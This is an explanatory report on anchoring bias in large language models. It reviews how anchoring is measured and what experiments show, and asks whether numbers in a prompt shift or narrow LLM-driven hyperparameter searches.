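# Anchoring in large language models: how numbers supplied in a prompt narrow a model's search

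## Anchors, search spaces and how the effect is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to land near a number seen just beforehand, even when that number is irrelevant. Psychologists have documented it in people for half a century. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often show a similar tendency. Engineers also use LLMs to search for good settings, designs or experiments, and the prompts for these searches usually contain a few numbers.

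A learning rate controls how far each training step moves a neural network's weights. Suppose a prompt asks a model to find the best learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1 and mentions that 0.0003 is the recommended value. The model then tries only values within a factor of three of the recommendation, between 0.0001 and 0.0009. Learning rates matter by ratio (doubling 0.0001 is about as big a change as doubling 0.01), so it makes sense to measure the search on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the allowed range is four factors of ten wide, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. The band the model tried is log₁₀(0.0009 / 0.0001) = log₁₀ 9 ≈ 0.95 factors of ten wide, so the search has covered about 0.95 / 4 ≈ 24% of the range. If the best setting is 0.01, which is about 33 times the recommended value, the model won't find it by searching further inside that band.

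The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training begins. Searches usually involve several hyperparameters at once. A configuration is one complete choice of values, such as a learning rate, a batch size and a depth. The search space is the set of all configurations that a search could try. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, write the search space as a product of axes, each of which is a range of whole numbers, a range of real numbers, a logarithmic range or a finite list of options. Because the space is a product, restrictions on separate axes multiply. A model that keeps to 24% of each of three axes stays within 0.24³, or about 1.4%, of the space.

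Whether this is a fault depends on why the model stayed near the recommended value. The number may have biased the model's choices the way numbers bias people's estimates. Or the model may have treated the recommendation as evidence, which it often is. The model may also search narrowly whatever the prompt contains, in which case its choices would have clustered around some other value without a recommendation.

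### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked the subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who had received a 10 and 45 among those who had received a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

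The wheel matters to the design. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, a review of the psychology, give two reasons for using numbers that are plainly uninformative. Any influence they have is clearly a bias, and subjects have no excuse for reading the number as a hint from the experimenter. A recommended learning rate is a different sort of thing, since whoever recommended it presumably had a reason. Chapman and Johnson accept that informative numbers can act as anchors too, but showing a bias then takes more work. Their example is a multiplication problem that Tversky and Kahneman gave to two groups of high school students, with five seconds to answer. The group that saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and the group that saw the same factors in ascending order gave 512. The information was identical, so the difference has to come from the early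 numbers getting too much weight. (The answer is 40,320.)

In this report, an anchor is any number or other concrete value in a prompt that may pull later answers or choices towards it. A value can be an anchor even if it has no effect or if following it would be correct. Psychologists disagree about what mental process causes anchoring in people, which is a separate question from how large the effect is.

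For the size, the usual measure is the anchoring index, which dates from 1995. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first had a calibration group estimate a set of quantities with no anchor. They then set a low and a high anchor for each quantity at the 15th and 85th percentiles of the group's estimates, which makes the anchors about equally extreme from one question to the next. The index is

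anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

For the wheel experiment, this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36, so the answers moved by 36% of the distance between the anchors. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers moved by the full distance.

A second version needs only one anchor, plus a control group that saw none:

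one-anchor index = (median answer after anchor − control median) / (anchor − control median).

Suppose, for illustration, that people who never saw the wheel had given a median estimate of 30. The high anchor would then have an index of (45 − 30) / (65 − 30) ≈ 0.43, and the low anchor would have an index of (25 − 30) / (10 − 30) = 0.25. The one-anchor version gives separate figures for the upward and downward pulls, which the two-anchor version combines into one.

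It also depends heavily on having a proper control. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* reports a survey in which people could not estimate the prevalence of foodborne diseases without a hint, so the researchers used an official prevalence figure instead of the control median. Their index therefore measures movement away from the official figure, which may be far from what people would have said unprompted.

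The same survey favors raw values over logarithms, on the grounds that the conversion distorts the data. Logarithms are more natural for learning rates, and the choice changes the result. If a model's median proposal is 0.001 without a recommendation and 0.0005 with a recommendation of 0.0003, the one-anchor index is 0.71 on raw values and 0.58 on logarithms.

### Applying the index to language models

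An experimenter can ask a language model the same question many times, each in a fresh conversation. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, queried each model 100 times with the high anchor and 100 times with the low one, then computed the two-anchor index from the medians. They took its absolute value because some models' answers moved away from the anchors on a few questions. This prevents opposite movements from cancelling in an average, but it also lets a model that moves away from anchors score as high as one that moves toward them. They counted a question as anchored when the two groups of answers differed significantly and the index exceeded 0.4, the bottom of the 0.4 to 0.6 range they cite for people. The wheel experiment, with an index of 0.36, would not have met this threshold.

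Some prompts include an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. For these, Huang and colleagues instead compared answers with and without the number and averaged the size of the relative change. This measure also ignores direction, so part of the result can be ordinary variation between answers. To guard against that, they used a significance test and required a change of at least 20%.

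*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) uses a one-anchor design based on management decisions. In the control version, the model chooses what share of a resource to allocate from eleven options between 0% and 100%. The treatment version adds only a question beforehand, such as whether the model intends to allocate more than 87%. The score runs from −1 to 1, so it can record movement in either direction.

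These design choices strongly affect the answer. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, computed the index for 2,430 versions of an anchoring test, combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The results ranged from below 0 to above 1. Vaccaro uses this to show how far a researcher's choices can steer a conclusion, and makes no claim about whether anchoring in LLMs is real. At the least, an index for "language models" in general means little unless the model, wording and question are also reported.

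### Searching in a loop

An anchoring test asks for one answer. A search asks for dozens, and each one depends on what came before. An LLM optimiser is a language model that proposes a configuration, receives its score, and proposes again until it has used up its evaluation budget, the number of configurations it may try. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, describe the cycle as propose, evaluate, revise:

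1. The model reads a prompt containing the task and the results so far, and names a configuration.
2. A program runs that configuration and returns a score, or an error message if the run failed.
3. The surrounding software adds the configuration and its result to the prompt, and the cycle repeats.

Classical search, meaning search without a language model, can follow the same cycle but stores what it learns in a different place. CMA-ES, for instance, draws its proposals from a bell-shaped distribution, then uses their scores to move, stretch or shrink that distribution. An LLM optimiser's weights stay fixed throughout the run, and each score changes only the text the model is given. Redko and colleagues therefore strongly emphasise the prior, which is what the model leans towards because of its training, before it reads any values in the prompt.

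Random search is at the other extreme and ignores the results altogether. Jain and Linares use it as their reference, drawing each value independently and uniformly, on a log scale for logarithmic axes. In the opening example, a random draw would land within a factor of three of 0.0003 about 24% of the time. Five draws in a row would all land there less than once in a thousand runs, so a model whose first five proposals all fall in that range is not choosing at random.

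A model that stays close to the numbers in its prompt may still be choosing well. Any search has to divide its budget between refining the incumbent (the best configuration found so far) and exploring configurations far from those already known to be good. Refinement usually brings small, dependable gains, while most exploratory trials fail and an occasional one finds a better region. Scores are also noisy. As Jain and Linares point out, a single training run gives one draw from a distribution, so an incumbent may rank first partly by luck.

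Bayesian optimisation, a family of classical methods, handles the trade with arithmetic. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, and for any configuration x that model supplies an estimated score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which tends to be larger far from anything already tried. The upper-confidence-bound rule then picks the configuration with the highest value of

μ(x) + κσ(x),

where κ is a constant that sets how much the uncertainty is worth. Say a configuration close to the incumbent has an estimated accuracy of 0.90 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and a distant one has an estimate of 0.86 with an uncertainty of 0.05. With κ = 2 the sums are 0.92 and 0.96, and the search goes to the distant configuration. With κ = 0.5 they are 0.905 and 0.885, and it stays near home. (When lower scores are better, as with a loss, the rule subtracts the bonus and picks the lowest value.)

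A plain LLM optimiser has no such term. A user can ask for bold proposals in the prompt, but no formula favours a region for being untried. How widely these models search in practice has to be measured, and those measurements are a large part of the case for attributing a narrow search to the model itself.

### How a number gets into the prompt

The opening example used an explicit recommendation. Numbers also arrive by less obvious routes, and they carry different amounts of information.

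- Someone writes down a recommended value. LLMTuna, an optimiser released with *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), lets an engineer attach an initial value to each hyperparameter and add notes on how the hyperparameters behave. It also accepts the training code, which may well have settings of its own written into it.
- The software evaluates a default before the model proposes anything. This is a seed configuration. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, started every run from the same one, a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) with 100 trees, a maximum depth of 16 and a minimum leaf size of 1. The model's first prompt showed it as the incumbent, with its score. A number of this kind comes with real evidence attached, though only about one point in the space.
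- The prompt contains an example. Instructions about the format of the answer often include a filled-in sample, and the sample needs values from somewhere. Redko and colleagues avoided this in their numerical tasks by printing a placeholder where each number should go. Examples can also come from the search itself: among the prompts in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), those for a method called LLAMBO add a few examples taken from earlier trials.
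- The prompt states bounds. Rodrigues and colleagues allowed between 50 and 500 trees, for instance. Bounds are there to rule values out, but they also suggest a scale and a midpoint.
- The prompt lists earlier trials with their scores. By the fiftieth trial that is 49 configurations, and in a plain LLM optimiser the model proposed nearly all of them. A search can in this way supply most of its own anchors.

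A prompt can hardly omit every number, because a model that cannot see the results of its search can only guess. Jain and Linares remove some of the numbers in what they call blind mode. This mode withholds the target score and the baseline and reduces the history to the configurations already tried and their scores, so that the model cannot copy a good answer from the problem description.

To find out whether one of these numbers affects the search, a researcher has to change it and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Huang, Malberg and Vaccaro all did this for single answers, by changing the anchor or by adding and removing it. Rodrigues and colleagues started every run from the same default, so their results can show that a model stayed close to the default, but not that the default caused this.

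### Shift and narrowing

A supplied number could change a set of proposals in two ways. It could cause a shift, moving their middle closer to the anchor, which is what the anchoring index measures. It could also cause narrowing, shrinking the part of the search space they reach. Three invented sets of learning rates, again between 0.00001 and 0.1, show that either can happen without the other.

| Prompt | Proposals | Median | Highest ÷ lowest | Share of log range spanned |
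|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 | 50% |
| Recommends 0.0003 | 0.00003, 0.0003, 0.003 | 0.0003 | 100 | 50% |
| Recommends 0.001 | 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 | 0.001 | 4 | 15% |

In the second row, the whole set has shifted down to the recommended value. The one-anchor index is 1, which means full adoption, but the search is as wide as before. In the third row, the median is unchanged, but the span has fallen from 50% of the range to 15%.

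The index is undefined for the third row because the anchor equals the control median, so the formula divides zero by zero. This gap matters because good defaults tend to be values that a well-trained model would have suggested anyway, and the entire effect of supplying such a number can be to narrow the search. The two-anchor version can also miss narrowing, because it compares only two medians. If recommendations of 0.0003 and 0.003 both left a model proposing 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002, the index would be 0 even though the search had lost most of its width.

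### Measuring how widely a search ranges

Narrowing needs a measure of its own. Coverage is the fraction of the search space, or of the known design options, that a run examines. For numerical spaces Redko and colleagues compute it from the smallest ball that has its centre at the average of the points tried and still contains all of them. If r is the distance from the average point to the farthest one, then

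coverage = volume of a ball of radius r / volume of the search space.

With one hyperparameter, the "ball" is an interval of length 2r. In the opening example, if the proposals reach both edges of the band and average to its centre, r is log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48 and the coverage is 2r / 4, the same 24% as before. With two hyperparameters, the volume is πr², so a radius of 0.2 covers about 13% of a square with sides of length 1. With five, the volume is (8π²/15)r⁵, and the same radius covers 0.17% of the corresponding unit hypercube. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only between searches of the same space.

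The ball can also overstate how much of the space was searched. One stray proposal can enlarge it greatly, and points inside it may be far from any trial. If half the proposals sit in one corner of the square and half in the opposite corner, r is 0.71 and the formula gives 157%, even though the search visited only two spots. A low figure is more trustworthy than a high one because a small ball contains every point tried.

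The second measure from Redko and colleagues, normalised trajectory length, is the straight-line distance from the first proposal to the last, divided by the total distance travelled between successive proposals. It is 1 for a search that always moves in one direction and about 1/√50, or 0.14, for one that wanders at random for 50 steps.

Normalised trajectory length measures how straight a search is, not how much of the range it covers. A search that tries learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻² in order has a normalised trajectory length of 1 and spans three quarters of the range. One that tries 10⁻³·⁵, 10⁻³·⁴, 10⁻³·⁶ and 10⁻³·⁴⁵ scores 0.11, because it keeps doubling back, and spans only 5%. The measure becomes informative when read alongside coverage, because a high value with low coverage indicates a search that moved in one direction but not far.

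Neither measure is defined in terms of an anchor. A run with a recommendation of 0.0003 and a coverage of 24% is a narrow search, but saying that the recommendation narrowed it implies a comparison with runs of the same model on the same task whose prompts recommend 0.003 or nothing. Those runs might be just as narrow.

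## The view that supplied numbers bias models much as they bias people

Researchers have made this kind of comparison many times for single answers, changing the number in the prompt while keeping the model and the question fixed. The case for calling the effect a bias rests on their results. If a model's estimate rises because an experimenter raised a number that carries no information about the answer, the model has made the same mistake that people made in the wheel of fortune experiment. A model that makes this mistake when estimating, pricing or bargaining would presumably also make it when picking a learning rate, although the experiments below don't test this.

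Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, ran an early experiment of this sort on GPT models, using hints that Huang and colleagues describe as facts and expert opinions. Stronger models stayed anchored, and Jhang (2026) reports in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that they did so even when told to ignore the hint. Those models are now several generations old. Expert opinions are also informative, and Chapman and Johnson considered informative numbers harder to use as proof of a bias, so a cleaner test needs numbers that nobody would defend following.

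### Anchors that carry no information

SynAnchors, Huang and colleagues' benchmark, has 100 questions and presents anchors in two ways. In 60 of the questions, the anchor is part of a comparison. The model is asked how many fjords there are in Norway, for instance, and whether the number is higher or lower than 2,500. It replies with one word, then gets the question again and has to give a figure. In the other 40, a stray fact, such as the slot machine result, comes just before the question, with no comparison. A system message forbids refusals and requires at least an estimate.

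A pull towards the anchor is a little surprising in the comparison questions, because the model's one-word answer stays in the conversation. Suppose a model could plausibly estimate either 800 or 3,000 fjords. To be consistent, it should estimate 800 after answering that the number is lower than 2,500, and 3,000 after answering that it is higher than 1,000. Its estimate would then be smaller after the high anchor than after the low one, which would make its anchoring index negative. Huang and colleagues found negative values on only a few questions.

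They tested eleven models, and the table lists seven of them in rough order of capability. As before, a question counts as anchored if it passed both the significance test and the threshold for size.

| Model | Mean index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Mean relative change, stray-number questions | Stray-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 0.62 | 68% |
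| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 0.23 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 0.27 | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 0.16 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 0.11 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 0.11 | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 0.32 | 33% | 0.08 | 5% |

Across all eleven models and both kinds of question, between 22% and 61% of questions were anchored. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the models anchor at least as much as people, whose index they put at 0.4 to 0.6. That is a generous reading. Six of the eleven reach 0.4, only two exceed 0.6, and GPT-4o and both reasoning models fall short of the range. (A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers.)

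As models become more capable, anchoring by stray numbers declines much faster than anchoring by comparisons. Qwen3 was anchored on 2 of the 40 stray-number questions but on 20 of the 60 comparisons. The two different thresholds may explain part of this large gap. The gap matters for search because a recommended learning rate is far more like the fjord comparison than the slot machine, since it is a figure for the quantity the model has to choose. A model's ability to disregard the slot machine is therefore poor evidence that it would disregard a bad recommendation.

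The percentages probably overstate how common anchoring is. Huang and colleagues describe their curation as yielding questions that "effectively elicit anchoring effects", and questions chosen even partly for that reason can't show how often anchoring occurs in general. They also dropped the largest and smallest 15% of answers, which doesn't change the median but shrinks the spread, making a t-test more likely to find a significant difference. The requirement that the index exceed 0.4 does at least guard against counting tiny shifts.

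AnchorBench, a newer benchmark that Borjigin and colleagues presented at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling, makes a related distinction. According to Jhang, it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and places both in several parts of the prompt. This design suits the problem of search well, since an LLM optimiser also receives numbers by several routes.

### Bargaining and pricing

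Estimating fjords has no consequences, and models might take more care when something is at stake. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested anchoring in simulated price negotiations between a seller model and a buyer model. A human seller who opens above the target price can distort the buyer's sense of what is reasonable and so raise the agreed price. The researchers instructed the seller models to use this tactic. In an earlier simulation by Xia and colleagues, buyers used an anchor to lower the agreed price.

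Takenami and colleagues also gave every buyer and seller a randomly generated personality based on the Big Five, the five traits psychologists most often use to describe people. They judged the negotiations by an objective measure and a subjective one. The anchoring tactic influenced the models as it influences people, though reasoning models were less susceptible. Personality did not correlate significantly with susceptibility.

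The result is useful because nobody asked the buyer for an estimate. But it is weaker evidence of a bias than SynAnchors, because an opening price gives the buyer information about what the seller might accept. Say a seller would accept anything above $60 and a buyer would pay anything up to $100. Any price in between suits both, and the one they agree on depends on what each believes about the other. A buyer who hears $120 may settle at $90, and one who hears $90 may settle at $75, without either changing its estimate of the item's worth. Telling the seller to anchor may also change its arguments, which the buyer reads, as well as its opening price.

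*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* tested five models on a single pricing scenario with no other party, running it 20 times per model under each of two anchoring conditions. GPT-4o had an anchoring index of 13.12%, or 0.13 on the scale used here, and GPT-4.5 had 5.67%. Each of the other three models gave the same answer in every run under both conditions. The paper concludes that anchoring is a quirk of particular models and not a general trait.

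Those three null results are weaker evidence than they seem. When a model returns the same price 20 times, the 20 runs provide about as much information as one, so the experiment effectively has one answer per condition for each of these models. The model may have been immune to the anchor, or it may have had a default price for this product that no moderate anchor would shift. In the second case, a different product could have given a different result. GPT-4o's susceptibility also varied with the task, as its index here is well under half the 0.34 it had on SynAnchors.

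The timing of a number matters too. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), the models recommended a price and were then asked once, "Are you sure?" Claude often switched to the suggested price, even when it was implausible. ChatGPT revised more cautiously. The recommendations Claude abandoned had been confident and well justified, so a user would have had no warning of the change from the first reply.

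The implausible suggestions are the strongest part of this evidence for the bias view. A plausible price might reflect something the user knows about the market, but an implausible one should make the model doubt the source. However, the challenge also puts pressure on the model, in addition to pointing back to a number. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the challenge the same, leaving out the suggested price in some conversations and varying it in others. If the final price rose and fell with the suggestion, the number would be causing the change. If models backed away from their first answer whatever the alternative was, they would be better described as deferring to the user. An engineer who asks an LLM optimiser whether it is sure about a learning rate, while a default value is visible to it, would be combining pressure with a supplied number.

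### How far the answer depends on the test

The main objection, illustrated by the two figures for GPT-4o, is that the size and even the direction of the effect depend on how the researcher builds the test. For example, Vaccaro's 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment covered nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families. The system prompt gave the model a human-like persona or an incentive, or was missing. The experiment delivered the anchor in three ways, labelled comparative, embedded and incidental.

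Vaccaro plotted the indices for all the combinations together in a specification curve. The curve runs from below 0, where the answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1, where they moved further than the anchors did. A researcher could reasonably have chosen any of these combinations and defended it in print. A published index is in effect one point on such a curve, and readers usually can't see what similar combinations would have produced.

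Testing several models doesn't fully protect against this. Vaccaro imagines a report of human-like anchoring "across three models from different families", which would sound like a robustness check. But there are 84 ways to pick three models out of nine, and 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 ways to combine system prompt, distance, delivery and outlier rule. That makes 84 × 54 = 4,536 possible three-model studies, even if they all use the same five questions. A single run takes seconds and costs cents, so a researcher could try many of these without noticing how many they had tried.

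Estimates of the typical human anchoring index differ. Vaccaro puts it at 0.3 to 0.6, while Huang and colleagues start the range at 0.4. GPT-4o's 0.34 on SynAnchors and Qwen3's 0.32 are therefore within Vaccaro's human range but below Huang and colleagues' range.

However, the spread on the curve exaggerates the uncertainty of a large benchmark, because each of Vaccaro's points comes from one question, and results from single questions are erratic. If the index had a standard deviation of 0.4 across questions, one question would give a poor estimate, but the mean of 60 questions would have a standard error of 0.4/√60 ≈ 0.05, small enough to distinguish GPT-4o's 0.34 from 0. Averaging over questions can't remove the effect of choices that stay the same throughout a study. For example, every SynAnchors question uses a system message that demands a concise answer and rules out refusal, and 1,000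 more questions under the same message would not show what happens without it.

Jhang varied one such choice, the format of the answer, in a controlled experiment. The experiment used 50 factual questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 new ones. Each question had two anchors, the true value multiplied by 1.5 and the true value divided by 1.5. In one condition, the prompt presented the anchors as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and included a higher-or-lower question. Jhang computed the index on logarithms, so an index of 1 means that answers after the high anchor were 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times those after the low anchor. An index of *a* corresponds to a typical ratio of 2.25ᵃ.

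Qwen3-8B, a small model run without its thinking mode, had a mean index of 0.946 when it gave a single answer, so its typical answer after the high anchor was 2.25^0.946 ≈ 2.15 times its answer after the low one. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them, the index fell to 0.338 and the ratio to about 1.3. For gpt-oss-120b, a larger reasoning model, the same change of format raised the index from 0.039 to 0.197. The measured gap between the two models was therefore 0.907 with single answers but only 0.141 with five estimates.

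The answer scale may also matter. In a pilot with arithmetic problems, GPT-4o-mini's answers differed by 3.27 percentage points between high and low anchors on a scale of 0 to 100, and by 0.87 points on a scale of 0 to 13. Each figure comes from only four problems, so they are suggestive at most.

### Whether new questions answer the objection

Part of the variation between tests comes from what the models learned in training. The classic anchoring questions are decades old and appear all over the internet. A model may have memorised the answer, in which case no anchor will change its response, or it may have been trained on descriptions of the experiment and reproduce the published result. In both cases, the index is weak evidence of how the model handles a number it can't check.

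Synthetic questions help test whether models show anchoring only because they remember the old experiments. For SynAnchors, DeepSeek-R1 generated candidate questions from a few human-written examples. People then kept the questions that were varied, had a verifiable answer and were unfamiliar to common models, and looked up the true values. Huang and colleagues also tested the models to confirm that they didn't know the answers beforehand. All eleven models still showed anchoring, so memory of the old experiments can't be the whole explanation.

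Memorised answers may have hidden anchoring more often than they caused it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a median anchoring index of exactly 0 on standard general-knowledge questions and 0.90 to 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. Naming the anchoring experiment in the prompt barely changed either figure. Someone who tested only the standard questions would have concluded that the model was immune to anchoring.

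If that pattern is general, it also changes how to read GPT-4o's mean index of 0.34 on the comparison questions. The model could be moving about a third of the way to the anchor every time, or it could be ignoring the anchor on most questions and adopting it almost fully on the rest. The published figures fit the second description quite well. GPT-4o was anchored on 36.7% of the questions, and if its index had been 0 on all the others, the anchored ones would have averaged 0.340 / 0.367 ≈ 0.93. The figures are also consistent with something in between, because a question with an index of 0.3 doesn't count as anchored but does raise the mean. Someone using a model to choose settings could allow for a consistent pull of one third, but not for occasional full adoption.

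Test questions can become familiar to newer models, though. The SynAnchors results come from models of 2024 and 2025, and when Jhang drew on the same questions in late 2026, the newest models behaved differently. Jhang published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data, as Vaccaro recommends, and included a check for models that could already give the true values. GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash triggered that check on the practice questions, so Jhang stopped treating their anchoring tests as confirmatory. The tests of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b remained confirmatory, and neither model showed a statistically significant pull toward the random number.

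GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 both had small average indices. The large effect came from Qwen3-8B, for which Jhang had planned no confirmatory test. These results are evidence against any claim that irrelevant numbers strongly bias language models in general, at least on factual questions. They don't rule out a small effect, which a test of 50 questions could miss. They also don't show what the newest models would do with questions they can't answer from memory.

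Search consists largely of questions like that. The best learning rate for a new network on a new dataset is not in any training corpus. A defender of the bias view can therefore grant that anchors have little effect on modern models when they know the facts, and still expect a prompt that recommends 0.0003 to bias the model's choice. The model will have some general knowledge of which learning rates tend to work, so the task falls somewhere between the fjords and the invented quantities. The tests described here give little guidance on how strong the anchor's effect is in such cases.

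### One answer and no score

In nearly all of these experiments, the test ends once the model gives a figure. The pricing challenge allows one revision and the negotiations run for several turns, but the model receives only an expression of doubt or an offer, not a measurement of how good its answer was. An LLM optimiser, by contrast, receives a score after every proposal.

An anchoring index of 0.34 could have a trivial or serious effect on a search, depending on how the model responds to feedback. Suppose a model would propose a learning rate of 0.001 without a recommendation, and a recommendation of 0.0003 pulls it 34% of the way there on a logarithmic scale, to about 0.00066. If the best value is 0.01, either first proposal is too low, and a few scores showing that higher rates do better could lead the model upward from both. The anchor would then have delayed the search by a trial or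 two. But the first proposal also starts out as the best setting found so far, and later proposals may cluster around it, so a small shift at the start could determine where the model runs all its trials.

The tests also measure shift, not narrowing. Huang and colleagues collected 100 answers for each anchor, enough to see whether a number reduces the variety of a model's answers as well as moving them, but their index uses only the medians. By that index, the three models in *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* that never changed their price are the least anchored of the five, yet their answers had no spread. Over twenty trials of a search, a model that answered this way would keep testing one configuration, unless the scores in the prompt led it to try something else.

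## The view that following a supplied number is often reasonable

If a model has no other information about a quantity, the number in its prompt is the best guide available. People also rarely recommend values at random. An engineer who writes that 0.0003 is the usual learning rate has probably seen it work, or copied it from someone who has. A model that moves its answer towards 0.0003 may just be using that evidence.

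Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, makes this argument about people. The essay discusses an experiment in which workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with an algorithm's predictions to help them. The experimenters said the algorithm was 85% accurate and chose training examples to match, but its accuracy on the real task was about 60%. When the algorithm was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers who saw none, and the experimenters called this anchoring bias. Collins replies that the workers had good reason to trust the algorithm, and that the same trust made them more accurate when it was right. On this view, nobody can call a judgment biased without first working out what the person should have done with the information available. (Some psychologists go further and defend anchoring in general as a sensible way to save effort.)

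### How much weight a number deserves

Bayesian statistics gives a standard for how far an estimate should move. Let x be the logarithm of the best learning rate. Suppose that before reading the recommendation, the language model's belief about x is a bell curve with its centre at m and a standard deviation of σ₁. The recommendation, r, equals x plus an error with a standard deviation of σ₂. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each value of x after reading r is proportional to the product of two bell curves:

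exp(−(x − m)² / 2σ₁²) × exp(−(r − x)² / 2σ₂²).

This product is itself a bell curve, and it peaks where (x − m)/σ₁² = (r − x)/σ₂². Solving for x gives the new estimate:

new estimate = (1 − w)m + wr, where w = (1/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Statisticians call 1/σ² the precision. The new estimate is therefore an average of the model's own estimate and the recommended value, with each weighted by its precision. Rearranging the first equation gives

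w = (new estimate − m) / (r − m),

which is the one-anchor index, with m as the control median. A positive index is therefore not enough to show a bias. An index of 0.34, GPT-4o's average on the fjord-style comparisons, would be exactly right for an estimator whose own precision was about twice that of the anchor. The formula can't produce an index below 0 or above 1, though, and Vaccaro found both.

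Researchers who study how people take advice compute the same ratio and call it the weight of advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimates it from people's answers before and after they receive advice. One of its summaries leaves out cases where the advice was within five units of the first answer, which avoids dividing by a very small number. A weight of zero can be a fault in that field, because it can mean someone ignored useful advice.

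Suppose a recommendation of 0.0003 is typically accurate to within a factor of two (σ₂ = 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). Without it, two models would each have proposed 0.001, one confidently and the other as little more than a guess.

| | Confident model | Ignorant model |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty, σ₁ | 0.1 (a factor of 1.3) | 0.9 (a factor of 8) |
| Weight on the recommendation, w | 0.01⁻¹ and 0.09⁻¹ give 0.1 | 0.81⁻¹ and 0.09⁻¹ give 0.9 |
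| New estimate | 0.00089 | 0.00034 |
| Remaining uncertainty | 0.095 (a factor of 1.2) | 0.28 (a factor of 1.9) |

The ignorant model has an anchoring index of 0.9 even though its reasoning is correct. Its standard deviation also falls by more than two thirds, to σ₁√(1 − w). Good reasoning about a recommendation can therefore narrow a model's beliefs as well as shift them.

### Knowledge and confidence

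The formula predicts that a model should ignore an anchor when it knows the answer and follow it closely when it doesn't. Joy Bose tested both extremes in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, using gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Some questions covered general knowledge, and others asked about invented commodities, which the model could not have read about. Bose varied the anchor and computed the index for each question. The system prompt presented the task as a study of anchoring bias in half the conditions and as routine estimation in the other half. It also described the model as agreeable, described it as skeptical, or gave no description. Each combination yielded 150 to 160 usable answers.

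The median index on general knowledge was 0 in all six combinations of label and personality. On invented quantities, the medians ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, and the lowest was for the skeptical personality when the prompt didn't mention anchoring. Mentioning anchoring raised the index slightly for all three personalities, so this kind of warning didn't help.

Bose gives two interpretations of the result. The label made no difference, which suggests that the model mechanically returns whatever number is present. But the anchor was also the only information in the prompt about an invented quantity, so using it as the estimate was arguably rational. The formula fits both ends of the result, since w approaches 0 as σ₁ approaches 0 and approaches 1 as σ₁ grows. So does the cruder rule of recalling the answer if possible and otherwise copying the number. The formula and the rule differ only for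 questions the model partly knows, which Bose hasn't yet tested. However, in 3 to 4% of the invented questions, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger, which counts against pure copying.

Choosing a learning rate belongs in that untested middle. The nearest evidence is from a 2026 Association for Computational Linguistics paper by Owusu and Feldman. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports their finding that confidence and post-training (the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant) both affect anchoring. Models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when their answers were accurate.

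This is what the formula predicts if σ₁ stands for how sure the model is. But the weight is only right if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. When the recommendation is fairly good, trusting it too little adds more error than trusting it too much. Suppose the confident model in the table overestimated its accuracy, and its guesses were really off by a factor of 8. If it gave the recommendation a weight of 0.1, its typical error would be a factor of 6.5, compared with 1.9 at a weight of 0.9. A model that is accurate to within a factor of 1.3 but gives the recommendation a weight of 0.9 has a typical error of a factor of 1.9, instead of 1.2.

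### The reliability of the source

The weight w should also depend on where the number came from. If a random process produced it, its precision as evidence is zero, so w should be 0 however little the model knows. This prediction best separates sensible use of evidence from bias, and models conform to it in some cases but not others.

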